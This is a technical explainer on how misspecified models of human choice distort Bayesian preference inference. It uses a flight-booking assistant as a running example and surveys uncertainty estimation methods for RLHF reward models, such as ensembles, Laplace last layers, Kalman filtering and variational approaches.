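A narrow posterior is good evidence only if the choice model behind it describes the traveller accurately. Suppose the traveller values an hour at 60 dollars and chooses more erratically than the designer assumed, so that the true β is 0.025 but the model uses 0.05. The assistant asks only about 40-dollar premiums. The traveller takes the more expensive flight 62 percent of the time, because 0.025 × (60 − 40) is 0.5. With β at 0.05, that rate implies that θ − 40 is 10, so the assistant settles on 50 dollars. After 400 choices, its posterior has a standard deviation of about 2 dollars, and the true value is almost five standard deviations away.

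Statisticians call this misspecification, because no value of θ makes the assumed model right at every premium. But at a premium of 40 dollars, θ = 50 reproduces the traveller's behaviour exactly, so nothing in those 400 choices looks wrong.

### Where the posterior settles when the model is wrong

Let P₀(c) be the true probability of each choice. The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far the predictions of a candidate θ are from it:

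$$KL(P_0 \,\|\, P_\theta) = \sum_c P_0(c)\,\log\frac{P_0(c)}{P(c \mid \theta)}$$

A candidate's divergence is zero if its predictions are exactly right and positive otherwise. On average, each choice shifts the logarithm of the odds between two candidates towards the one with the smaller divergence, by the difference between their divergences, so the odds grow exponentially. At a 40-dollar premium, the divergence is 0 for θ = 50 and 0.028 for θ = 60. After 400 choices, the evidence typically favours 50, the wrong value, over 60, the true one, by about 70,000 to 1.

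Berk proved in 1966 that the posterior concentrates on the candidates with the smallest divergence. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* extends this to models too flexible to be described by a finite list of parameters, and characterises how fast the posterior concentrates. The bell curve in Kleijn and van der Vaart's theorem is centred near the point of smallest divergence, and Brunel's version also covers wrong models.

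The width of that bell curve can also be wrong, and Bochkina (2022) reviews why in *Bernstein - von Mises theorem and misspecified models*. Let D be the average curvature of the log-likelihood per choice, and V the variance of its slope. The posterior variance from n choices is 1/(nD), but the variance of the estimate across repeated records is V/(nD²). If the model is right, D equals V and the two variances agree.

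Suppose the assistant spreads 400 choices evenly over seven premiums from 0 to 120 dollars. The premiums lie symmetrically around 60, so the errors from the wrong β cancel and the posterior centres on the true value. But the assistant reports a standard deviation of 2.7 dollars when its estimate has one of 3.3, and its 95 percent interval contains the truth about 89 percent of the time. If the true β were 0.05 and the assistant assumed 0.025, it would report a standard deviation of 4.5 dollars when the actual one was 3.6. *Misspecified Bernstein-Von Mises theorem for hierarchical models* (2023) also finds that intervals from a wrong model can be too narrow or too wide, depending on the true distribution. *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020) warns that the actual coverage of such intervals can be arbitrarily far from the stated level.

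A wrong model requires more conditions than a correct one even to settle on the closest candidate, as *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) shows with examples. In a simulation from *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014), about half the data points were scattered around a flat line and the other half lay exactly on it. The model assumed the same amount of noise everywhere. The flat line was among the candidates and was the closest to the truth, but as data accumulated, the points lying exactly on it caused the posterior to move to ever more complicated curves.

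### How much a wrong model of the person costs

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) shows that a slightly wrong model of a person can, in the worst case, lead to a badly wrong inferred reward. For any task with continuous actions and any set of demonstrations, the paper constructs a hypothetical person who behaves almost exactly as the model assumes, but whose inferred reward has a squared error more than half the largest possible. This person departs from the model only at the exact actions that appear in the data, and real people's biases are unlikely to line up with a dataset in this way.

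They rule out such constructions by assuming that the logarithm of each choice probability is strongly concave in θ, with a curvature of at least c. The expected squared error in θ is then at most

$$\frac{2}{c} \times \text{average } KL(\text{person} \,\|\, \text{model})$$

For the flight assistant, if θ is known to lie between 40 and 60 dollars, the bound limits the error to about 20 dollars, while the actual error is 10. Because the bound applies to the squared error, halving the divergence lowers the limit on the error only by a factor of about 1.4. The bound also becomes useless when c is close to zero, which happens when the choices reveal little about θ.

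Hong and colleagues tested this with simulated people who were short-sighted or who underestimated how often a robot would slip, and then with real people playing a moon-landing game. For the game, they trained a program to imitate ten players, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash early, and then changed the assumed model in steps from a near-perfect pilot to the imitation. The error in the inferred reward fell as the model came closer to the players. This is encouraging, but the only unknown in the game was the position of the landing pad, a single number. They also computed only one best estimate each time, so the tests don't show whether a posterior's width would have indicated the error.

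The usual assumption of Boltzmann choice can be far from the truth. *Human irrationality* (2021) compares inference that uses the right model of a person's bias with inference that always assumes Boltzmann choice. The wrong assumption did far more harm than the differences between biases. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because a much larger one is more than four steps away. An observer who assumes Boltzmann choice concludes that the two rewards are about equally good.

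#### Options the person never had

Suppose a booking site hides the more expensive flight, and the traveller buys the only one on the screen. That purchase gives no information about θ. But if the assistant's model includes both flights as options, its mean for θ will fall from 30 dollars to about 25, as it did after a real choice in the three-value example.

Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) studied such mistakes in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, using four simulated grids with a goal, patches of lava and a cost for each step. A simulated person demonstrated the best route available to them, and a robot inferred the reward from it twice, once with the right list of available routes and once with a wrong one. The table gives the results for 24 cases of each kind. Regret here is the value lost by using the wrong list instead of the right one, so it can be negative.

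| Error in the robot's list | Could the person take the best route? | Effect on confidence | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves out real options | Yes | Too confident | 0.04 |
| Adds options the person lacked | Yes | Too cautious | −0.04 |
| Both | Yes | Usually too confident | −0.001 |
| Adds options the person lacked | No | Usually too cautious | 0.23 |
| Both | No | No clear tendency | 2.06 |

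The median regret was zero in every row, so most wrong lists did no harm. The average in the last row comes from a few very large regrets, the worst of which was 24.7. In one example of this kind, the person had only two poor routes and took the one with slightly less lava. The robot's list contained that route and several shorter ones with less lava. Since the person had apparently picked the worst route available, the robot concluded that they wanted long walks through lava, when they actually wanted to avoid them.

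Freedman and colleagues suggest erring towards a long list, which makes the last row less likely. Their one test with a realistic bias shows the limits of this advice. The simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal. The robot's longer list also included routes that didn't, and the regret was still 0.67. At least the robot was too cautious rather than too confident.

#### Beliefs mistaken for preferences

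A traveller may also be wrong about the flights. Suppose θ is 30 and β is 0.05 as assumed, but the traveller thinks the more expensive flight saves two hours when it saves one. The time saved seems worth 60 dollars to the traveller, who therefore buys that flight 73 percent of the time at a 40-dollar premium. The assistant infers that the traveller values time at 60 dollars an hour, twice the true figure, and will overspend to save time.

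Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, examine this problem for people who compare short clips of a robot's behaviour. They contrast three assumptions about how people score a clip. The first adds up the rewards within the clip. The second scores each action by how much worse it is than the best one, which depends on what the person thinks will happen next. The third adds the rewards in the clip to the person's own estimate V of what will follow:

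$$\text{score} = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t, a_t) + V(s_T)$$

The third lets the system learn r and V separately, so a false belief about the future affects V but not r. Marklund and Van Roy prove that r then ranks outcomes as the person does, if the person's choices between clips reflect some consistent view of what comes next.

Two simulated people wanted a robot to reach the same corner of a 5 × 5 grid, but one wrongly believed that the robot could leave through one wall and reappear at the opposite side. The method recovered the same reward from both, but needed roughly 15,000 comparisons to bring the error down to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Showing clips that end in the same place speeds this up, because V then cancels out. The third model also works if people use the first scoring rule, since V can be zero everywhere. All three models fail if people use the second rule and have false beliefs.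 The simulated people followed the third rule exactly, so the experiment shows that the method works when people score clips that way, but it doesn't show how real people score them.

### Predicting a new kind of choice

A designer can test the assistant by holding back some of the traveller's choices and checking whether the assistant predicts them. But if those choices also have a 40-dollar premium, an assistant that is wrong about the traveller's preferences can still pass the test. It predicts 62 percent and observes 62 percent, however many of these choices the designer holds back.

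At a 60-dollar premium, the assistant predicts that the traveller will take the more expensive flight 38 percent of the time, but the traveller takes it 50 percent of the time. With 100 choices, the standard error is 4.8 percentage points, so the gap is 2.5 standard errors. Allowing for the assistant's uncertainty about θ reduces the gap to 2.3 standard errors, which chance would produce about one time in 40. An 80-dollar premium is a stronger test. The assistant predicts 18 percent, the traveller takes the more expensive flight 38 percent of the time, and 25 choices are enough for a gap of 2.5 standard errors. In general, the test is most useful where the system will have to extrapolate, and the designer should choose questions that resemble the decisions the system will face.

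The failed prediction also suggests a repair, which is to let β vary. The rates of 62 percent at 40 dollars and 50 percent at 60 dollars then give θ = 60 and β = 0.025. With 400 choices at the first premium and 100 at the second, the standard deviation of θ is roughly 8 dollars, four times what the assistant had reported. A model with two unknowns can fit two rates exactly, so this fit doesn't confirm the repaired model. The designer can test it at a third premium of 100 dollars, where it predicts a rate of 27 percent.

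A posterior can predict well and still be unsound. Grünwald and van Ommen found that the average of many bad candidates can get a better logarithmic score than the best single candidate in the model. A designer who scores only the averaged prediction could therefore approve a posterior that puts most of its probability on wrong values of θ.

### Calibration, and why simulated travellers prove little

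An assistant's predictions are calibrated if, for example, events it gives a 70 percent probability happen about 70 percent of the time. To test this, a designer groups the predictions by stated probability and compares that probability with how often the travellers in each group made the predicted choice. The assistant that believes the figure is 50 dollars is perfectly calibrated at a 40-dollar premium, but this doesn't show that it is calibrated at other premiums, so the designer needs to test each kind of choice separately. Pooling all premiums can also hide errors, because predictions that are too high at one premium can cancel those that are too low at another.

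Calibration of θ itself is a stricter requirement. Intervals that the assistant calls 95 percent should contain the true θ for about 95 percent of travellers. Statisticians sometimes use a weaker standard. *Reliable Bayesian Inference in Misspecified Models* (2023) calls an interval well calibrated if it contains, with the stated frequency, the parameter value whose predictions are closest to the data. The assistant's interval of 46 to 54 dollars meets that standard because it contains the closest value, 50, even though the traveller actually values an hour at 60.

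Nobody can look up a real traveller's θ, so designers often test on simulated travellers. They draw a θ from the prior, generate choices from the assumed choice model, run the inference and check whether the interval contains θ. If the computation is correct, 95 percent intervals will contain θ 95 percent of the time on average, because the simulation draws θ and the choices from the same joint distribution that Bayes' rule uses. This holds whether or not real people choose by the Boltzmann model, so passing the test is not evidence about people. The test is still worth running because a failure reveals a programming mistake or a poor approximation.

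Simulated travellers are more informative when they break the assumptions. With β at 0.025, θ at 60 and 400 choices at a 40-dollar premium, the assistant's 95 percent interval contains the true value about one time in 500. When the test is repeated with other values of θ, the estimate is always halfway between 40 dollars and the true value, so the assistant does well only for travellers who value an hour at close to 40 dollars. A designer can run similar tests with hidden flights, false beliefs about delays, or errors that grow with the price. These tests cover only the violations that someone thought of, and the designer still needs real choices to learn which ones occur.

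### Comparing rival choice models

A designer can also fit several choice models to the same record and see which one makes the record most probable. Models with β at 0.05 and 0.025 fit the 400 choices at 40 dollars equally well. When the 100 choices at 60 dollars are added, the best fit with β at 0.025 typically makes the full record about 12 times as probable as the best fit with β at 0.05 does.

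In repeated records of the same size, that factor would commonly fall anywhere between about 1 and 100. *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (Oelrich, Ding and colleagues, 2020) documents the same instability in published research. One economics study had compared nine versions of a model and given one of them a probability of 0.99. Oelrich and colleagues resampled the data 1,000 times. In 35 percent of the samples, one version received a probability above 0.99, but five different versions did so across the samples. In a study of 25 people's brain scans, the original data gave a probability of 1.00 that sound entered the network through one brain region, but a noticeable share of the resampled datasets conclusively supported another.

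Using linear regression, they trace the overconfidence to three conditions: the models approximate reality in very different ways, have a lot of flexibility that they don't share, or underestimate how variable the data are. A designer who compares only β = 0.05 and β = 0.025 risks the first condition. Giving β a continuous prior avoids forcing a choice between two distant values. The designer can easily check the result by resampling the traveller's choices and repeating the comparison.

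Some competing models don't need to be told apart. Suppose another model keeps β at 0.05 but assumes that the traveller picks at random 47 percent of the time. With θ = 60, it also predicts 62, 50 and 38 percent at premiums of 40, 60 and 80 dollars. The two models differ noticeably only at extreme premiums (at 120 dollars, the new one predicts 26 percent and the earlier one 18). Both put the value of an hour at 60 dollars, so the assistant can book flights without knowing which is right.

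### Low β as a warning

These comparisons all assume that at least one candidate is adequate. Bobu and colleagues proposed in 2020 that a robot also estimate how well its best hypothesis explains what a person does. If even the best θ fits the behaviour only when β is very low, the person may care about something the robot's hypotheses leave out, and the robot should learn less from that behaviour.

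For example, a traveller with β at 0.05 might value an hour at 80 dollars but also be willing to pay 80 dollars to avoid leaving before dawn. Half of the faster flights leave before dawn, and the assistant doesn't record departure times. It sees the traveller take the faster flight 61 percent of the time at a 20-dollar premium, 50 percent at 40 and 39 percent at 60. The best fit is θ = 40 with β at about 0.023, less than half its true value. The assistant therefore wrongly concludes that the traveller chooses erratically and has only a mild preference for saving time.

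A low β alone isn't enough to distinguish a missing preference from carelessness, because a traveller who really values an hour at 40 dollars and chooses carelessly would produce the same overall acceptance rates. The difference shows up when the flights are separated by time of day. At a 40-dollar premium, the traveller who dislikes flying before dawn accepts 88 percent of the faster daytime flights and 12 percent of those before dawn, while the careless traveller would accept about half of each. A designer who finds a low β should therefore check whether the apparent mistakes cluster by time of day, airline, airport or anything else in the booking data. If they don't, carelessness becomes more plausible, though the data may lack the relevant feature.

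### Counting each choice for less

A designer who distrusts the choice model but can't repair it may reduce the weight of the evidence. Tempering raises the likelihood to a power η below 1:

$$P_\eta(\theta \mid c) \propto P(c \mid \theta)^{\eta}\,P(\theta)$$

At η = 1 this is Bayes' rule, and at η = 0 the evidence has no effect. The earlier correction for correlated choices, which multiplied each log probability by n_eff/n, was a form of tempering.

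With η at 0.1, the 400 choices count as 40. The standard deviation grows from about 2 dollars to about 6.5, and the 95 percent interval now runs from 37 to 63 dollars, which includes the true value. The centre stays at 50. *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering* (Ray, Avella Medina and Rush, 2026) cites the general result that, with plenty of data, tempering at a fixed power changes the variance but not the centre. The protection is also temporary, because after 4,000 choices at the same power the standard deviation is back to about 2 dollars and the interval again excludes the true value.

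Tempering is easy to confuse with lowering β, but only lowering β changes the assumption about how often the traveller makes mistakes. Halving β from 0.05 to 0.025 raises the assistant's estimate from 50 to 60 dollars, because the model now gives mistakes a higher probability at every price. Tempering with η set to 0.5 keeps the assumption but relies on it less, which leaves the estimate at 50 dollars and only increases the standard deviation, to 2.9 dollars.

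The best case for tempering comes from simulations like the one with the flat line. Grünwald and van Ommen choose the power with a method called SafeBayes. For each candidate power, it goes through the data in order, computes the log-loss of each θ on the next observation, and averages those losses over the tempered posterior from the earlier observations. It then picks the power with the smallest total. Averaging the losses of individual values of θ, instead of scoring their combined prediction, penalises a posterior spread over bad values that happen to predict well together. With 100 data points, SafeBayes chose a power of about 0.4 and predicted well where ordinary Bayesian inference did badly. When the model was correct, SafeBayes did hardly any worse than ordinary inference.

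Bochkina questions how much of the failure was due to the wrong likelihood. In an example from the same line of work, with 40 inputs and 100 observations, she finds that the priors were strong enough to pull the answer away from the best-fitting values, and that weaker priors would largely avoid this. Grünwald and van Ommen say that further study is needed to determine whether similar failures occur in real data.

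The case against tempering is that it often changes very little. McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive performance of power posteriors*, prove that once the posterior has concentrated, every power within a fixed range gives nearly the same predictions, whether or not the model is correct. The flight assistant, for example, predicts 38 percent at a 60-dollar premium whether η is 1 or 0.1, while the traveller's real rate is 50 percent. McLatchie and colleagues conclude that tempering cannot by itself fix bad calibration caused by a wrong model. They accept that it can help with small samples, and in one of their simulations the power still mattered for some datasets of 100 observations. Tempering may therefore still help an assistant that has only a few dozen choices from a new traveller.

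Their result concerns predictions, and a wider posterior can still be useful for decisions that depend on how uncertain θ is. But the power, η, is difficult to choose. One rule that Bochkina reviews matches the reported width to the estimate's real variability. With a single unknown, this means setting η to D/V. For the seven evenly spaced premiums, the rule gives 0.67 and restores the 95 percent coverage. With only 40-dollar premiums, D equals V, so the rule gives 1, which means no tempering. The power of 0.1 that brought 60 dollars back into the interval could not have come from the data.

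Other methods for choosing the power from the data give different results. Ray and colleagues compared five of them on simulated regressions with 100 to 5,000 observations, including a version in which the model left out a relevant variable. SafeBayes and ordinary leave-one-out cross-validation, which tests how well a model predicts each observation from the rest, gave a roughly constant power. When the variable was missing, a Bayesian form of cross-validation gave powers that shrank in proportion to 1/n. The total weight of the evidence then stops growing, so the posterior never narrows beyond a certain point. That may be appropriate if the model's error doesn't shrink either. In other settings, however, the same method sometimes gave an infinite power, which amounts to complete certainty.

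For the flight assistant, adding a second premium is a better remedy than tempering. Tempering at 0.1 gives an estimate of 50 dollars with a standard deviation of 6.5, while 100 choices at a 60-dollar premium, with β left free, give an estimate of 60 dollars with a standard deviation of 8. Tempering makes more sense when the designer has reason to doubt the model and can't ask a different kind of question.

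## Representing the uncertainty in reward models and language models

A flight assistant with three candidate values of θ can compute its posterior with three multiplications. Companies that train language models on human feedback have a much larger θ to infer. They use a reward model, usually a language model with an added output layer that scores each response. It learns from pairs of responses in which someone has marked the better one, with the Bradley-Terry formula as the choice model. The preference parameter θ is then the full set of the network's weights, thousands of them in a small network and billions in a large one. Ordinary training finds one setting of these weights that fits the data well, but it doesn't show how many others would have fitted equally well.

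### Why the exact posterior is out of reach

The denominator of Bayes' rule sums one term for every possible θ. A network with 4,000 weights, each allowed only two values, has 2^4000 settings, a number with more than 1,200 digits. Ramachandran and Amir avoided that sum on smaller problems by drawing samples, but here each step of the sampler has to run a different network over all the comparisons. The posterior also has a huge number of peaks. Swapping two hidden units and their connections gives a different θ that makes exactly the same predictions. Other peaks correspond to different explanations of the data, and a sampler can stay near one of them for its whole run. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, call such sampling the gold standard for accuracy but very difficult to scale to large models.

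The posterior is also hard to store. A bell curve over n weights needs a table of n² variances and covariances, or 16 million entries for 4,000 weights and 16 billion billion for 4 billion weights. Practical methods therefore keep only a few samples, treat most of the weights as known, or restrict the posterior to a convenient shape.

When only one parameter is unknown, we can compute the exact posterior and use it as a benchmark. Suppose the traveller's θ has a normal prior with a mean of 30 dollars and a standard deviation of 20, β stays at 0.05, and the traveller buys the more expensive flight once at a 40-dollar premium. Numerical integration gives a posterior with a mean of 40 dollars and a standard deviation of 18.2.

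### Ensembles

An ensemble is a set of reward models trained on the same task. Each starts from different random weights and is trained on the comparisons in a different order, sometimes with its own resampled version of the data. The average of their scores serves as the reward, and the standard deviation serves as the measure of uncertainty.

This recipe is not derived from Bayes' rule, and the spread depends on where the randomness enters. If five copies of the one-number flight model learn from the same 100 balanced choices, all five reach the same θ, because there is only one best fit. Their spread is zero, although the posterior standard deviation is about 4 dollars. If each copy learns from its own resample of those choices, the spread is about 4 dollars, which matches the posterior. Networks have many good fits, so the members of an ensemble differ where the data don't determine the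 answer, but nothing guarantees that they differ by the right amount. A small ensemble also gives a noisy estimate of the spread. With five independent members, the estimated standard deviation is typically off by about a third, and with 20 by about a sixth.

Training an ensemble of complete reward models multiplies the compute by the number of models, so designers usually have the members share most of the network. *RewardUQ*, which compares methods for measuring uncertainty in reward models, includes two such ensembles. One puts 20 small networks, called heads, on top of a single frozen language model. The other trains eight adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that modify every layer. A third method, Monte Carlo dropout, trains one network and then scores each response 20 times with different random parts switched off. Dropout takes little compute, but Zhou and Biyik cite evidence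 that it approximates the posterior poorly.

Ensemble members that share a network can also share its errors. If the frozen language model's features barely register departure times, all 20 heads may agree about a flight before dawn and so understate the uncertainty. Ensembles can also exaggerate uncertainty. Adding the same constant to every reward leaves every comparison unchanged, so each member's rewards could drift by a different constant. The members would then appear to disagree about rewards while agreeing on every choice. *RewardUQ* (2026) adds a penalty that keeps rewards centred on zero to prevent this drift, and notes that designers often overlook this step.

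### A Bayesian last layer

A reward model's last layer usually computes a weighted sum of features that the rest of the network extracts from the response. If the designer freezes the rest of the network, only the last layer's weights remain uncertain, and the problem becomes much like inferring the weights on price, duration and stops.

The Laplace approximation finds the most probable weights, measures how sharply the logarithm of the posterior curves downwards there, and replaces the posterior with a bell curve that has the same peak and curvature. For the single flight purchase, the most probable θ is 40 dollars. The prior contributes 1/20² = 0.0025 to the curvature and the choice contributes 0.000625. The total of 0.003125 gives a standard deviation of 17.9, compared with the exact figure of 18.2.

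For a whole layer, let d be the difference between the features of the two responses in a comparison, and p the predicted probability of the observed choice. The curvature is a matrix:

$$H = \lambda I + \sum p(1-p)\,d\,d^{\top}$$

Here λ sets the strength of the prior, and the factor p(1 − p) is the one that made lopsided flight choices uninformative. For a response with features z, the standard deviation of the reward is

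$$u = \sqrt{z^{\top} H^{-1} z}$$

A response is uncertain if its features point in a direction that few comparisons have covered.

In its tests, *RewardUQ* follows earlier work in leaving out the factor p(1 − p), because the factor changes with every new estimate and recomputing it takes a lot of computation. Since p(1 − p) is at most 0.25, leaving it out makes each comparison count at least four times as much as it should. In the flight example, after 16 balanced choices and before counting the prior, the assistant would report a standard deviation of 5 dollars instead of 10 dollars. *RewardUQ* forms an interval by multiplying each method's standard deviation by a fixed factor, which is 0.5 for the last layer and 2 for the heads and for dropout. The interval's width therefore depends partly on the designer's settings, and only a calibration test can show whether it is right.

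A Bayesian last layer needs little more computation than a single reward model. Its bell curve covers only one peak, so for the map-drawing participant whose record fitted two kinds of driver, it would describe one kind and omit the other. It also includes no uncertainty about whether the frozen features are adequate, so more comparisons reduce its estimated uncertainty even if the feature that explains the person's choices is missing.

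### What the comparison of methods found

*RewardUQ* trained reward models on three datasets of about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 preference pairs and tested them on a standard benchmark. The reward models started from the Qwen 3 language models, with 0.6 to 32 billion weights, or from versions of these that others had already trained on about 26 million preference pairs.

They count a prediction as confident if the intervals for the two responses' rewards do not overlap. Let T and F be the numbers of correct and incorrect predictions, and CT and CF the numbers of those that were confident. The score for ranking the methods is

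$$\frac{CT}{T + 0.2F} - \frac{CF}{F + 0.2T}$$

Suppose a reward model gets 80 of 100 comparisons right. If it is confident in 50 of its correct answers and 5 of its 20 mistakes, it scores 0.46. It would score 0.40 if it were always confident and 0 if it were never confident.

The Bayesian last layer scored highest in most settings but fell behind the ensemble of heads on the smallest training set. The starting model and its size mattered more than the choice of method. Starting from a network already trained on preferences helped the last layer and the heads most, since both depend on frozen features. With a general-purpose starting model, the adapters and dropout did better because they adjust more of the network. Most earlier work had used general-purpose starting models, so improving the starting model looks more promising than building a more elaborate ensemble. Larger models brought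 diminishing returns, which the researchers attribute to greater overconfidence.

Calibration differed less. For every method, predicted probabilities differed from observed frequencies by less than 0.1 on average in the two models examined most closely, which have 0.6 and 4 billion weights, and usually by less than 0.1 across all models. The smaller models mostly predicted probabilities near 0.5, and were slightly overconfident when they predicted probabilities further from it. For the bounds, the average error was below 0.01 in the two models and usually below 0.04 across all models, but it rose sharply for the ensemble of heads on the largest general-purpose model.

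These calibration results are less reassuring than they look. The researchers chose each method's settings partly by requiring good calibration on separate data, which would make the methods look alike. The error for the bounds counts only violations, so an interval from 0 to 1 would have zero error. The researchers also didn't train a language model with any of these rewards, so the comparison can't show whether penalising uncertain rewards during training would be useful with better uncertainty estimates.

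### Filtering in a small subspace

All of these methods learn from a stored collection of comparisons. But an assistant that learns from one person needs to update after every choice, preferably without revisiting the old ones. Zhou and Biyik's method, PreferenceEKF, uses an extended Kalman filter, an algorithm engineers use to track moving objects from noisy measurements. The filter represents its uncertainty as a bell curve and adjusts the curve after each observation.

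A bell curve over all the network's weights would be too large, so the method first finds a small set of directions in which to vary them. It trains the network briefly on eight labelled comparisons, saves 200 snapshots of the weights along the way, and extracts 200 directions from these. If A is the matrix of directions and θ* the final snapshot, every candidate network has the form

$$\theta = Az + \theta_*$$

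Only the 200 numbers in z are uncertain, so their covariance matrix has 40,000 entries. Choosing the directions at random also works. It requires more directions but lets the method start without any labelled comparisons.

When a new choice arrives, the filter replaces the curved choice model with a straight line through the current estimate. For a single unknown with mean μ and variance s², let p be the predicted probability of the dearer flight, H the slope of that probability as θ changes, and V the variance the designer assigns to noise in the choice. With y equal to 1 for the dearer flight and 0 for the cheaper one, the update is

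$$K = \frac{s^2 H}{H^2 s^2 + V}, \qquad \mu_{\text{new}} = \mu + K(y - p), \qquad s^2_{\text{new}} = s^2(1 - KH)$$

In the flight example, p is 0.38 and H is about 0.0118. If V is p(1 − p), or 0.235, the new mean is 40.1 dollars and the standard deviation is 18.0, very close to the exact answer. But Zhou and Biyik fix V at 0.07, which suits their simulated annotators, who give the wrong answer roughly one time in ten. With that setting, one purchase would move the mean from 30 to 53 dollars and lower the standard deviation to 15. V therefore affects the weight of a choice much as β does. Zhou and Biyik report that performance was sensitive to V and to the other two noise levels. One of those two adds a little variance before every update, like the earlier model of drifting preferences. Because the straight line depends on the current estimate, the order of the choices can slightly affect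 the result, which it never does in an exact update.

The researchers tested the method on 12 simulated robot tasks, each with eight initial comparisons and 60 more. On held-out comparisons, it predicted the simulated annotator's choices better than an ensemble, dropout and a Laplace approximation over the whole network. It did about as well as a method that samples only the last layer's weights (p = 0.064), but took about 12 minutes compared with 780. It is faster partly because it doesn't retrain on old comparisons. When the researchers limited the other methods to a similar amount of computation per update, those that rely on repeated training failed to learn, while last-layer sampling still worked, but more slowly.

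The ensemble had only five members in the main test, while every other method drew 100 samples. Zhou and Biyik therefore repeated the test with five samples each, and the filter still predicted best. The table compares the methods in a separate test of how they scale. It shows the average logarithm of the probability assigned to the right answer. Guessing at 50 percent gives −0.69.

| Number of models used | Filter | Ensemble | Dropout |
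|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.22 | −0.52 | −0.77 |
| 100 | −0.26 | −0.31 | −0.72 |

A score of −0.22 corresponds to a typical probability of 0.80 for the right answer, and −0.52 to 0.60. A much larger ensemble nearly closes the gap, though each figure averages only three runs. The filter also had the lowest average calibration error of the five methods, but Zhou and Biyik report those averages for only one task.

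The evidence has clear limits. The main experiments used networks with two layers of 64 units, and Zhou and Biyik say it is unclear whether the approach would work for reward models the size of modern language models. Choosing the most informative comparisons did not help the filter significantly more than choosing them at random (p = 0.077). The filter estimated rewards better than the other methods did, but this did not lead to better robot behaviour. None of the methods predicted well when the comparisons came from crowds of real people, probably because the people wanted different things.

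### Variational methods, and a user variable that carries no information

Variational methods turn the search for a posterior into an optimisation problem. The designer picks a convenient family of distributions q, such as bell curves, and the computer searches for the member that maximises

$$E_q[\log P(c \mid \theta)] - KL(q \,\|\, P(\theta))$$

The first term is larger for distributions that make the observed choices probable, and the second penalizes distance from the prior. If the family contained the exact posterior, the search would find it. For the single flight purchase, the best bell curve has a mean of 40 dollars and a standard deviation of 18.2, which match the exact posterior to the nearest tenth. With a poorly chosen family, the fit usually covers only one peak or is too narrow. For instance, a family that treats θ and β as independent cannot represent the ridge along which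 they trade off.

In large models, a network usually learns to output q directly, so the system doesn't need a new search for every case. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach because the exact posterior for its model has no usable formula. The model describes each response by a few non-negative factors and keeps distributions over how strongly each factor is present and how much it counts towards the reward. This requires one large language model instead of an ensemble.

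*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (Hong, Tang and Wang, 2026) describes a reward model that takes example comparisons as input when scoring a new pair. It outputs a probability μ that the first response is better and a concentration τ, which together define a distribution over that probability. The model agreed with the usual safety labels 69 percent of the time with one example and 89 percent with 32. When the examples showed someone always preferring the harmful response, agreement with the reversed labels rose from 55 to 88 percent. An ordinary reward model agreed with the reversed labels only 13 percent of the time because it can't adapt to new examples.

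The concentration, τ, also rose with the number of examples, N, but the designers had trained the network to be more confident when it had more examples, by weighting the penalty for leaving the prior by 1/N. That weight is the same for 16 independent examples as for 16 near-copies of one, so the rise in τ doesn't show that the confidence is calibrated.

A system can also infer a variable for each user, as in variational preference learning, which Poddar and colleagues introduced in 2024. One network, the encoder, reads a user's past comparisons and outputs a bell curve over z, a list of numbers that describes the user. A second network, the decoder, scores responses given z. In principle, z serves the same purpose as θ, and the width of the bell curve shows how much the system has learned about the user.

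Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that z can end up carrying no information, a problem called posterior collapse. On a dataset with four types of simulated user, who cared about helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness or following instructions, the encoder gave every user the same bell curve. This happened with both language models and all three penalty strengths they tried.

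Collapse can be an easy way to score well in training. The decoder receives the full text of each response and can predict the average user's choices without z. If the encoder then outputs the prior for every user, the penalty falls to zero. Noisy comparisons make collapse more likely because z is at first too unreliable to help the decoder, which learns to predict choices without it.

The table shows the results for the larger language model at an intermediate penalty. A component of z counts as active if it varies noticeably from user to user.

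| Reward model | Accuracy, two user types | Accuracy, four user types | Active components (two types, four types) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reward for everyone | 62.6% | 57.4% | none to count |
| Variational preference learning | 62.7% | 57.1% | 91%, 0% |
| Kim and Kim's version | 63.7% | 62.2% | 97%, 96% |

With two user types, 91 percent of the components were active, yet the method predicted no better than a single reward for everyone. A variable can change from user to user without improving predictions, so a designer should check both.

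For each user, Kim and Kim imagine another who makes the opposite choice in every comparison. In the runs that worked, the encoder gave the imaginary user the opposite mean and the same spread, so their remedy penalises an encoder that doesn't. It also changes how z is computed and how strongly z affects the score. Reversing all of someone's choices is also a useful test of any such system, because if the predictions don't change, the system isn't using that person's record. All the users were simulated types with one fixed concern each, so the gain for real people may be different.

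Collapse is particularly misleading when a system measures uncertainty by drawing several values of z and comparing the resulting rewards. The bell curve is as wide as the prior, which correctly indicates that the system has no information about the user. But the decoder does not use z, so every draw gives the same rewards and the measured uncertainty is zero.

### Disagreement among people and ignorance about one person

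Suppose half of all travellers value an hour at 10 dollars and half at 50. A reward model with one θ for everyone is trained on 10,000 of their choices about whether to pay 40 dollars more for a flight that saves an hour. On average, they choose the faster flight 40 percent of the time. The model's estimate is therefore about 32 dollars an hour, with a standard deviation of about 0.4, even though no traveller values an hour at that amount. The members of an ensemble trained on the same choices would also agree closely on this estimate.

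For a new traveller, the right starting belief assigns a probability of 0.5 to each value, 10 dollars and 50 dollars, which gives a mean of 30 dollars and a standard deviation of 20. Another 10,000 choices by other people would barely change this belief, since they would only confirm how the population divides between the two values. If this traveller buys the more expensive flight once, the probability that their value is 50 dollars rises to 0.77.

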